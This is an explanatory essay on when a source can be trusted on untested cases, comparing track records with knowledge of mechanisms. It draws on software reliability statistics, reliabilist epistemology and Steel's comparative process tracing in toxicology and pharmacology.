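# Trusting a source because of its record or because one knows how it works

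## What are the two grounds for trusting a source where it cannot be checked?

Much of what people believe comes from sources they cannot check. A patient accepts a diagnosis, a pilot in cloud relies on the altimeter, a bank grants a loan based on a scoring formula, and many people now ask AI systems about subjects they do not know. Philosophers who study knowledge give two main reasons for relying on such a source. The source may have a good record, meaning that its answers were right whenever somebody checked them. Or we may understand how it arrives at its answers, and so see why they should be right.

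On familiar questions, a source's record and an understanding of how it works mostly support trusting the same sources, so it hardly matters which of the two a person has. They can lead to different judgments when a source is used for a kind of question on which nobody has checked it.

### Two adding programs

Suppose two computer programs add whole numbers. Testers have tried both on every pair of numbers of up to four digits, 100 million pairs, and both were right every time. One program stores all 100 million answers in a table and prints the one for the pair it receives. The other adds the way children learn at school. It lines the two numbers up on the right, adds the last digits, carries a one if the total passes nine, and does the same in the next column to the left.

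On ten-digit numbers, the table program will print an error or a wrong answer because its table has no entries for them. (A table for all pairs of numbers up to ten digits would need 10²⁰ entries.) The column program should still be right. In each column it adds two digits and a carry of zero or one, which makes 200 possible steps, and the four-digit sums have already used all of them. A longer sum only repeats these steps.

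The record does not distinguish the programs even though the tests covered every case in their range. Running the same sums another thousand times would not help, but reading the code would show the testers at once which program they had.

Earlier writers have contrasted storing answers with working them out. The online essay *Artificial Addition* describes an imaginary world where pocket calculators hold a table of sums, typed in by experts, for numbers from zero to one hundred, and philosophers dispute whether such a machine really adds. A user mainly needs to know what the calculator does with one hundred and one, which is not in the table. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, the philosopher Lyons distinguishes three ways of multiplying: looking up the answer in a large table, repeated addition, and the digit-by-digit method taught in school. He counts them as different processes, although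 all three compute the same function.

Real systems can be harder to sort. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested AI models from the previous two years, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on a hundred sums at each length from one digit to a hundred. Accuracy dropped well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of error, shifting one number sideways against the other and getting a carry wrong where the column total was 9 or 10, accounted for 62.9 percent of GPT-5's errors and 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's. The carrying errors looked largely independent, with each borderline carry going wrong with the same probability *p*, so a sum with *n* such carries comes out right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

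In random numbers about one column in five is borderline, so by that formula a system with *p* at 1 percent and no other fault gets more than 99 percent of four-digit sums right but only about 83 percent of hundred-digit sums. Such a system has neither a table that runs out nor a procedure that works at any length, and we should expect it to have a good record on short sums. Developers have since replaced the models in the experiment, so the measured error rates apply only to those models.

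### Source, record, mechanism

A *source* is anything whose answers we might rely on, such as a person, a formula, an instrument, a scientific model or an AI system. Its *track record* is the tally of its right and wrong answers on cases that somebody checked. Its *reliability* is the share of right answers it gives, or would give, over some range of cases, checked or not. A claim about reliability therefore has to specify the range. Both programs are perfectly reliable on four-digit sums, but only one is on ten-digit sums. Lyons imagines a process that yields mostly true beliefs beside some rocks but stops doing so a few feet away, and he sees no obvious general rule for how far it must keep working to count as reliable.

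The words "or would give" matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes reliability as a frequency, which concerns what actually happens, from reliability as a propensity, which also covers what would happen in other possible circumstances. If nobody ever enters a number above 9,999, the two programs are equally reliable in the frequency sense. A person about to enter a larger number needs to know the propensity.

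*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives a standard definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its examples come from biology. In one, a nerve cell releases transmitter molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, changing its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. The organisation includes the two cells being close enough for the molecules to cross.

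The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) compares several definitions of a mechanism. Stuart Glennan at first required that the parts interact according to causal laws, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen that the whole perform a function, and James Woodward that one could change the behaviour of each part without changing the rest. All of these definitions include a set of parts, the things those parts do, and an organisation that makes them together responsible for some phenomenon. Many philosophers now accept this as a minimal definition, and by that definition a computer program has a mechanism as much as a nerve cell does.

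The minimal definition of a mechanism leaves out the word "regular" so that it covers mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. Under this definition, the fact that a source's mechanism produced a right answer yesterday implies nothing, on its own, about whether it will produce one tomorrow.

*Mechanism knowledge* is knowing how a source produces its answers, rather than how often they were right. It comes in degrees. Machamer and colleagues draw a mechanism as a chain, A → B → C, in which each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for, understanding of the mechanism has a gap.

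*Extrapolation* is the inference that what held in the cases studied also holds in cases that differ from them in ways that might matter. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, discuss extrapolation in medicine, where doctors apply a trial's average result to patients unlike those who took part. They call a controlled trial a black box because it compares the outcomes of treated and untreated patients without showing how the treatment leads to them. The least demanding way to extrapolate is *simple induction*, which means applying the result to new cases unless there is a known reason not to. Howick and colleagues think it fails too often to serve as a general rule. Even the antidepressants that work best in adults have doubtful effects in children.

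### Three claims that are easy to run together

Somebody who trusts the column program with a ten-digit sum relies on three claims. The record claim is that the program was right on the cases that testers checked. The mechanism claim is that it works by adding columns and carrying. The persistence claim is that it will keep working that way on new cases.

Each of the three claims can be true, or known, without the others. The record claim holds for both programs, though only one of them adds by columns. A programmer who has read the code but never run it may know how the program works without having any record for it. The persistence claim goes beyond the other two combined, because they describe the program as it was when somebody examined it.

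Suppose the column program now stores its finished total as a signed 32-bit number, a common format whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. Every sum of two nine-digit numbers fits, but almost no sum of two ten-digit numbers does. When a sum doesn't fit, the program prints a wrong answer, even though the column method is still sound and a person who had studied only that part of the code would describe it correctly.

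Understanding how a source works justifies trusting it on a new case only if its mechanism gives right answers on inputs of the new kind, is still in place when the new input arrives, and is not disturbed by anything else. Reasoning about the mechanism can establish the first condition. For example, a short proof shows that column addition works for numbers of any length. The other two conditions are separate facts about the new occasion. Machamer and colleagues include this requirement in their account, which holds that mechanisms work in the same way, always or for the most part, "under the same conditions". When they predict what a changed base in DNA would do to a protein, they add the proviso that the mechanism of protein synthesis "operated as usual".

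The table program shows that it is not enough either for a source to keep working the same way. The program will fail on a ten-digit sum because it will search its table, as it did for all the others. Knowing how a source works can therefore be a ground for distrusting it, and in this example only that knowledge could have warned a user whose record of the program showed no errors.

Medicine offers examples of both conditions. Howick and colleagues take the first from two advocates of evidence-based medicine, one of them Glasziou. If a trial excluded everyone over 60, its result probably holds for a patient of 61, because the relevant bodily processes change slowly. It may not hold for a patient of 90, because those processes have had time to change and the mechanism may no longer be in place. With St John's wort, a herbal remedy, the problem is interference. In the laboratory it stimulates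 a family of enzymes that break down many drugs, including many steroids, so one would expect it to lower steroid levels in the blood. A clinical study suggested that it did not lower the levels of one group, the androgenic steroids, presumably because some other process in the body compensated.

The laboratory finding about the enzymes may have been correct, but the researchers did not know everything else that goes on in a patient. The philosopher Daniel Steel has pointed out that extrapolating in this way risks being circular. To know that a mechanism runs undisturbed in a new case, one may already need the knowledge of that case that the extrapolation was meant to provide.

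### Reliability without understanding

Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, set out in a 1979 paper, implies that a person who relies on a source does not need any of this knowledge herself. On this theory, a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one whose results are mostly true. The required proportion is well above one half, but Goldman left it otherwise vague because the notion of justification is itself vague. Ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning are reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. Reasoning justifies a belief only if its premises are also justified. The believer need not know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that it is there, even though she has no theory of vision. Some philosophers have extended this line of thought to AI systems whose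 steps nobody can follow.

Laurence BonJour's objection of 1980 concerns a man called Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief comes from his reliable power, yet most readers feel that Norman is not justified in holding it. Goldman later replied that people reach such verdicts by comparing a process with mental lists of those they have found reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles entries on the unreliable list.

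Norman's case is weaker evidence against trusting track records than it first appears, because he has no record of past successes, just as he has no idea how he gets his beliefs. If he had written down five hundred such beliefs and found them all true, he would seem much less irresponsible. The case is evidence against relying on a reliable source when one has no sign that it is reliable.

The philosopher John Hardwig stated the worry about ignorance more broadly, calling a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that it need not be, because a novice who cannot assess the expert's reasons may still have reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. He lists five kinds of evidence for this, including the expert's past record. He also gives an example in which a single fact about method destroys trust. You sit in a parked car with your eyes closed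 and hear somebody describe the make and colour of each passing car. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

Goldman's blindfolded man has no record, but suppose you had checked him on a hundred cars and he had been right each time. You would conclude that the information reaches him some other way, perhaps from a friend with a radio. Whether to believe him in the next street would depend on whether the friend can see that street, and the hundred successes are no evidence of that.

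The charge of blindness is strongest here. A user who has only the record is in an excellent position on four-digit sums, but on ten-digit sums she cannot tell whether the program is using the table or adding by columns. If its answer is right, for all she knows it is right by luck. A reliabilist may reply that if the program does add by columns, her belief comes from a reliable process and is justified. But the process that produces a belief belongs to many types, each with its own rate of success, and critics have long complained that reliabilists have no principled way to choose among them. This is known as the generality problem. Lyons proposes to go by the exact step-by-step procedure, together with the psychological variables that affect how it runs. By that standard the two programs use different processes from the start. But a user who has seen only right answers cannot apply the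 standard, so she still has to find out whether her belief meets reliabilism's conditions for justification.

### Where the two grounds have met a test

Medicine has tested the two grounds against each other most openly, because doctors can compare what a treatment ought to do, given how the body works, with what it did in a trial. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, notes that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and that they still did not understand general anaesthesia well. He also names treatments, such as rest for recovery, that reasoning about the body had supported but that controlled studies suggested were useless or harmful. Psychologists have made a related comparison between clinicians, who form a picture of the individual patient, and formulas fitted to past patients. Metrologists,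 who study measurement, have to vouch for instruments in ranges where they have no standard to compare them with, and safety engineers have to judge the risk of failures too rare to turn up in any affordable test. The newest tests come from AI research, where some researchers examine the inside of neural networks and check whether what they find predicts behaviour on inputs unlike any in the training data.

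## How much does a good track record show, and about which cases?

### Three thousand trials without a failure

A track record is most informative when the source fails at some fixed rate *p*, no trial affects another, and the trials are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the source. Suppose a tester runs *n* such trials and sees no failure. The probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because the source gets each trial right with probability 1 − *p*.

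If *p* is large, a clean run would be a surprise. Statisticians commonly draw the line at one chance in twenty and look for the value of *p* at which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing AI systems, lists the exact counts as 29 trials without a failure for a bound of 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

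This is a bound at 95 percent confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the failure rate were above the bound, so clean a run would have happened at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that the source's failure rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, since a perfect source and one that fails once in a million trials will nearly always produce the same clean record of 3,000.

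### Failures too rare to test for

An error rate of 0.1 percent is tolerable in many uses, but not in a computer that controls an airliner. The most quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. If each hour counts as a trial, setting 3/*n* equal to one billionth means testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

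Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different argument. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million.

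In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. On average, the first failure would come after 1.14 million years of testing a single unit, or 114 years of testing 10,000 units at once. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical target for software errors because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating them. It recommended good engineering practice instead, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this provided far less assurance than was needed.

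Some people who accept the arithmetic reply that more evidence is available from large fleets. A million copies of a product, each used for 3,000 hours, would supply all 3 billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini agree that statistics from very many copies have shown some complex products to be extremely reliable. They give the example of Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But this evidence comes in only after people have begun to depend on the product. The copies also share their faults. If the software mishandles a particular date, every copy will mishandle it on the same day, and a million copies running on earlier dates would give no warning.

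Computers have since made simulated testing much cheaper. Looking back on the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcome this but note that it then matters more whether the test itself can be trusted, including the simulator and the program that marks the answers. They also correct readers who thought they had proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

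Prior knowledge can also shorten the test, as Zhao and colleagues work out for self-driving cars. According to the research organisation RAND, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*n* rule, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The 55 vehicles Google was testing at the time of RAND's report would have needed about 23 years to do this, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

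Suppose an assessor is already 90 percent confident, perhaps from checks on the car's simple backup systems, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues assign the other 10 percent to the least favourable case, which here is a car that only just misses the required standard. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence, so the test has to multiply them by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which the test has to multiply by 171, and that takes 476 million miles.

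Much now depends on the prior belief, which somebody has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's past successes do little to justify it. If all *n* earlier products written with a method met the requirement, and nobody knows anything else about the method, the expected chance that the next product will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes in ten products give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new product falls short.

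A given number of tests can show more when the testers also know the program's code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar 2026) describes a safety monitor that receives small numbers far more often than large ones. Inputs below 50 make up 99.43 percent of the total, and an automated proof shows that they all lead to the same correct answer. Testers then need to sample only the remaining 0.57 percent, where each trial is worth 176 trials spread over the whole range. In the paper's experiments on programs with rare failures, proof combined with sampling needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

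### Cases the record did not sample

The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises safety claims that use a single accident rate for all miles. If a car was tested mostly on quiet motorways, that rate may be too low for other roads.

Suppose that 150 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in rain and none in snow. The bound on the failure rate in rain is then 3/150, or 2 percent, which is twenty times the overall bound. The record sets no bound for snow, because it would look the same even if the source failed there every time.

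Even a small doubt about whether new conditions are harder can require much more testing. Zhao and colleagues consider moving the car with 69 million fatality-free miles in one city to another. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe there, it needs no further test. With 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles, and with 80 percent, about 170 million, more than twice the original test. Driving in the first city can't provide this confidence, because it depends on how the two cities compare.

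It is often unclear which part of a record applies to a new case. Suppose a doctor has diagnosed pneumonia from 2,000 chest X-rays and was right on 95 percent of them. She was right 80 percent of the time on patients over 80, and 98 percent of the time on images from a new machine. Her next patient is 85, and his image comes from the new machine. He belongs to both groups, so it is unclear whether he should expect her to be right with a probability of 80 percent or 98 percent.

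Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A case belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and the rates alone don't show which one to use. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. In this example neither class contains the other, so his advice doesn't help us choose between them. Patients over 80 whose images came from the new machine would form a narrower class, but if the doctor has seen only three of them and was right each time, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent for the error rate.

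Knowing why the doctor makes errors might help. Perhaps she misreads older patients' images because these patients cannot hold their breath, which blurs the images. If the new machine takes images too fast for them to blur, the 98 percent is the better guide. This knowledge of the mechanism can't be learned from the two percentages.

Engineers face the same problem when they judge a new product by the record of earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building software that lands an aircraft is similar to building software that relays the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. They found no convincing way to measure the similarity between software projects, so they could not tell how much one project's record should count for another.

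### Does ignorance justify extrapolation?

Simple induction avoids the choice of class by extrapolating a result unless there is a known reason not to. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of a book by Daniel Steel, sets out Steel's objection that this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know. Suppose two people read the same trial of a drug in adults. One knows that children break the drug down differently, so she has a reason not to apply the result to children. The other knows nothing about children's bodies, so the rule lets him apply it until he learns about the difference, and in a field nobody has studied it would let people extrapolate any result to any case.

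Trott adds that someone who knows nothing either way has no more reason to assume similarity than difference. The rule also gives no guidance once a difference is found, although a result may still hold in a weaker form.

The best defence of simple induction is that some presumption of sameness is unavoidable. Every new case differs from the old ones in countless ways, including its date, so someone who demanded proof that each difference was harmless could not rely on the source for even one more trial under the old conditions. A defender can also say that "no known reason" should mean no reason found after a proper search. If researchers have compared children with adults at the points where drugs tend to act differently, and found no difference, they have evidence that the result carries over. Someone who never opened a textbook has no such evidence. People can also check the presumption's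 own record by counting how often results of a certain kind have held up in new settings.

This answers Steel's objection, but the rule it defends is more demanding. Researchers need some idea of which differences matter before they can search in the right places, and they have to choose a reference class again before they can count past successes. The rule is a reasonable default where results usually carry over and mistakes can be found without much harm or expense. Neither condition holds for a new drug given to children or a new flight computer.

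### Why some records reach further than others

Two records of 3,000 clean trials can support very different conclusions. A tester who runs all the trials in one kind of condition gets a bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate in that condition, and no bound for any other. A tester who runs 300 trials in each of ten conditions gets a bound of 1 percent for each. The second tester also has some reason to expect success in an eleventh condition, because whatever the source depends on has stayed in place through nine changes. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ does not cover that inference, so its strength is a matter of judgement.

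The value of a record also depends on which errors the trials could have exposed. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have revealed an error in the claim if there were one. She calls such a test severe. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure severely tests the claim that a source fails less than once in a thousand trials of that kind, because a worse source would probably have failed at least once. The same trials may barely test a claim about how the source works. For example, getting 100 million four-digit sums right would not show whether a program adds or looks answers up.

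An example from Butler and Finelli shows how a long record can be a weak test. To guard against faults, some designers have separate teams write three programs for the same task and use the majority answer, assuming the programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the assumption is right, a given pair will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose instead that some pair fails together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would still have about a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failures. An engineer who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

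Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 percent of the inputs, often enough for joint failures to show up, and joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

Finally, a record describes the source as it was during the trials. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program whose makers repair it after each failure. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault may be, so they see no way to regain confidence except to run the program for a long time again. Late repairs may not be worth this risk, since in data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

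Zhao and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a new version of a car as to a new city. An assessor who has 69 million clean miles on the old version and is 99 percent confident that the new one is no worse still needs 19 million more. The same problem arises when developers update an AI system after testing. People and instruments can change without any announcement. A doctor's eyesight or the spring in a gauge can deteriorate for years while users keep citing the old record.

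## Does knowing the mechanism escape the extrapolator's circle?

A record of clean trials sets no bound on the failure rate under untested conditions. Knowing the mechanism can fill that gap for the column program, because testers can read the same code that will add two ten-digit numbers. Most extrapolation is harder, because people have studied one system and want to know about another. For example, toxicologists feed a chemical to rats to find out what it would do to people. Philosophers call the rats the *model* and the people the *target*. Understanding how the chemical acts in rats helps only if it acts in much the same way in people, and somebody has to show that it does.

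### The circle

Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In a passage that Trott quotes, he notes that people have a reason to extrapolate only if studying the target directly cannot tell them enough. Toxicologists, for example, test a chemical on rats because they cannot give it to people and wait for the effects.

This leaves them with a dilemma. If they know little about how the chemical acts in people, they cannot show that rats are a good model. If they know enough to show that it causes the disease in people by the same steps as in rats, they already know that it causes the disease in people, and the rat studies add nothing. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. Some critics of animal research think the circle is vicious, but Steel takes it as a challenge to explain how partial knowledge of the target population can be enough.

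In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, Russo (2009) notes that Steel sets a second condition, which he calls the problem of difference. A model and its target nearly always differ in ways that affect the result, so an account of extrapolation has to work despite these differences.

Together, the two conditions rule out some easy answers. Reiss (2018) points out in *Against external validity* that no animal resembles the target in every relevant respect, so requiring this of a model would rule out all extrapolation from animals. Researchers usually turn to rats because they cannot run the test in people, so treating the result in rats as a hypothesis to test in people is seldom an option.

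### Comparing only where it matters

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. Suppose a chemical causes a disease in rats through a chain X → A → B → Y. X is swallowing the chemical, A is a substance the body makes from it, B is the damage this substance does to cells, and Y is the disease.

Researchers first work out the causal chain in the rat, starting from the cause or from the disease. They then identify the steps where people are likely to differ from rats in a way that would change whether X causes Y. Steel's example is metabolism, since the way a body processes a compound often decides whether it causes cancer. Finally, they compare rats and people at those steps only. If A is the only doubtful step, they need human data on A and can take the rest of the chain from the rat.

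Steel adds a shortcut for chains with several doubtful steps. A difference early in the chain matters only if it changes something later, so researchers can compare a late step instead of the earlier ones. Suppose a dose of X produces 100 units of A and 10 units of B in rats, and researchers can measure only B in people. If people given the same dose also show about 10 units of B, any difference in A has not affected B. If they show 1 unit, something earlier in the chain must differ, though researchers cannot tell what from B alone.

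Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, note two requirements that Steel places on this shortcut. First, every path from X to Y must pass through B, because measuring B would miss any effect that took another path. Second, the earlier steps must leave a distinctive mark on B. If tobacco smoke causes the same damage, finding 10 units of B in smokers does not show that any of it came from X.

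The method supports a modest conclusion, which Russo sets out. Steel assumes that X does not raise the risk of Y by one mechanism in the model while lowering it by another. On that assumption, if the whole chain is intact in at least some people, X counts as a cause of Y in the human population. Suppose the chain is intact in 30 percent of people, and X raises their risk by 10 percentage points and does not affect anyone else's. The average risk then rises by 3 points. An extrapolator who knows only that the chain is intact in some people can conclude that X harms some people, but not how many or how badly. Even this conclusion would fail if X also protected people by a route absent in rats.

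### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons from moulds on crops such as maize and groundnuts. Scientists have known for decades that aflatoxins cause liver cancer in rats and that exposed people have a higher risk of cancer. The human finding is only a correlation, which something else in the lives of exposed people might explain, and a trial that fed people aflatoxin would be unethical. Experiments on mice did not find that aflatoxins cause cancer. Simple induction can't settle whether they cause cancer in humans, because it supports extrapolating from mice as much as from rats, and the two results conflict.

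Bodies process many foreign chemicals in two phases. In phase I, enzymes alter the molecule, which can make it more reactive. In phase II, other enzymes neutralise the product so that the body can get rid of it. Rats, mice and people all turn aflatoxin B1, the most common aflatoxin, into the same product in phase I, and mice do so faster. Mice then neutralise that product extremely well in phase II, whereas rats and people do not. This second difference is the one that matters, so anyone who compared only phase I would wrongly expect mice to be in more danger than rats.

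In the livers of living rats, the product that remains binds to DNA at the base guanine, forming complexes called DNA adducts. Affected cells had unusually frequent mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaced a guanine–cytosine pair. Researchers found the same effect in bacterial and human cells outside the body. They also found these mutations in activated oncogenes, which are genes that can drive tumour growth, in rats exposed to aflatoxin but not in unexposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for people than the mouse.

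| Step | Rats | Mice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I makes the reactive product | Yes | Yes, faster | Yes, the same product |
| Phase II neutralises it | Poorly | Very well | Poorly |
| The expected mutations | Found in living animals | No result given | Found in cells outside the body |
| These mutations in activated oncogenes | Found after exposure | No result given | Inferred from rats |
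| Cancer | Experiments show that aflatoxin causes it | Experiments did not find it | Correlation with exposure; cause inferred |

There is thus good human evidence for the early steps but little for the later ones. Howick and colleagues note that the study behind the choice of the rat over the mouse used human blood samples in the laboratory and measured no clinical outcomes. The evidence for the steps from a mutated cell to a tumour comes from the rat.

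The adducts nevertheless provide a good check on the earlier steps. They form after both phases of metabolism, so their quantity reflects the combined effect, and they contain the aflatoxin product itself, so another poison could not have produced them. Trott reports that human cells had substantially more of them than rats did, and suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower limit for the effect in people. He cautions that the difference might arise because the human cells were studied outside the body and the rat cells in living animals.

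### Is this more than an analogy?

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, had earlier described extrapolation as a kind of analogy. As Reiss reconstructs his argument, if people and laboratory animals show the same symptoms, and a certain factor causes the symptoms in the animals, then it also causes them in people. Guala added that the animals and people must be relevantly similar, but Steel complained that this did not specify where to look for the similarity. Guala replied in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010), which calls Steel's method the best analysis of extrapolation so far but argues that it improves on the analogical approach only in its details. Steel has conceded that his method is a form of analogy, though Russo thinks this does not alter the basis of Steel's project.

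The aflatoxin case supports Russo. Someone arguing from general resemblance could have chosen the mouse as easily as the rat, and someone comparing only phase I would have had no reason to reject the mouse. The instruction to compare the steps where a difference is likely and would matter led researchers to phase II, where the two animals differ. However, following the instruction depends on knowing the relevant biochemistry, since a researcher who did not know that species differ in how they neutralise poisons would not have known where to look.

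Guala also suggests that some extrapolations need no process tracing. One good candidate, which he had studied in detail, is the US Federal Communications Commission's auctions of broadcasting licences in the 1990s. Economists tried out different auction rules in the laboratory, and the commission then ran the real auction under the rules that had worked best, keeping it as close as possible to the experiment. The results matched expectations. The organisers did not have to find out whether the real auction resembled the experiment, because they had designed it to. As Reiss observes, this works only for people designing something new, and some differences between the laboratory and the world will remain.

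### Is the rat still needed?

Howick and colleagues argue that comparative process tracing never escapes the circle, and they use Steel's own example against him. Researchers know that phase I is similar in rats and people because they studied it in people, and Howick and colleagues say this human study makes the rodent study redundant. They make the same argument about phase II and about late steps through which every effect must pass. If researchers know where these bottlenecks lie in people, they no longer need to know what happens before them in rats. For the steps after a bottleneck, researchers must study people to learn whether they are similar in both species.

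This argument treats knowledge of one step as if it were knowledge of the outcome. The human studies showed that people make the reactive product and neutralise it poorly, but not that it leads to tumours if it stays in the body, which researchers learned from rats. Without the rat studies, they would have had only a correlation in people and a suspicious molecule. They also needed the human measurements to tell whether rats or mice were the better guide to humans.

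*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* (2020) turns this division of labour into a general scheme. Human studies can often show that a cause and an effect go together, but they have trouble excluding other explanations. Animal experiments can exclude these, but only for the species tested. Evidence that the two species share a mechanism makes it more credible that the human correlation is genuine. Each kind of evidence is weak on its own, but in favourable cases the three together can establish that the cause operates in people.

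Part of the objection remains. In the aflatoxin case, nobody compared the last steps, from mutation to tumour, in living people and rats. Howick and colleagues consider only two possibilities, that such steps are known to be similar or known to differ. But researchers can also have indirect reasons to expect similarity, such as what biologists know about how damaged genes affect cells in many species. Steel's method therefore reduces the circle to a smaller assumption about the steps that nobody compared. How far to trust the conclusion depends on how good the reasons for that assumption are.

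### Paths that nobody compared

Howick and colleagues raise three problems besides the circle. One is that people often misunderstand mechanisms or know only part of them. Physicians once bled their patients because of a plausible but mistaken theory about how the body makes blood. Even when a known mechanism works as expected, a drug can also act through another one. Some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths, and thalidomide relieved morning sickness but caused severe birth defects. Howick and colleagues therefore ask how researchers can know that they have found the bottleneck and that no other path bypasses it.

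Animal tests can fail to predict a drug's harm in people even when the species share the step that matters for its intended effect. This happened with TGN1412, an antibody that activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. Researchers hoped to use it against autoimmune diseases and cancer, and tested it on two species of monkey in which the part of the receptor outside the cell has exactly the same sequence as in people. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the highest dose that had done the monkeys no observable harm. They suffered a cytokine storm, in which immune cells and the signals between them stimulate each other out of control and damage the organs. According to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a likely explanation is that the cells behind the reaction carry CD28 in people, but the corresponding cells in monkeys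 do not.

Howick and colleagues also doubt that knowledge from tightly controlled laboratory experiments carries over to ordinary patients any better than clinical trial results do, a doubt suggested by the case of St John's wort. Their remaining objection is that a mechanism may not behave regularly. Drugs for epilepsy can cause seizures, and antidepressants can make depression worse. If the same mechanism can have opposite effects, we may find it in both model and target and still be unable to predict which effect it will have. A defender may say that some undiscovered factor explains each reversal. Howick and colleagues reply that this assumes determinism, which needs its own argument. Even if the defender is right, an undiscovered factor can't be used to predict the next patient's reaction.

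*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* answers that these problems are not equally serious for every claim. Predicting what a drug will do inside a cell requires much less knowledge than predicting what it will do to a whole person, which requires knowing the mechanism and everything else in the body that might interfere. In one experiment, researchers gave four statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, to three strains of yeast, one of which carried the human gene for the enzyme that statins block. Yeast has no heart and does not make cholesterol, but it makes a related substance by a similar series of reactions. The researchers found that statins cause cells to increase the activity of many other genes involved in these reactions, and experiments on human cells were consistent with this.

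Howick and colleagues themselves accept some uses of mechanisms. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan can show which kind a patient had. The circle hardly arises here, because doctors can observe the decisive step in the target itself. Their other example is benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have reduced liver function, so doctors should have suspected the danger. In both examples, knowing the mechanism helps identify patients to whom a trial's result does not apply.

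### Finding one difference or excluding them all

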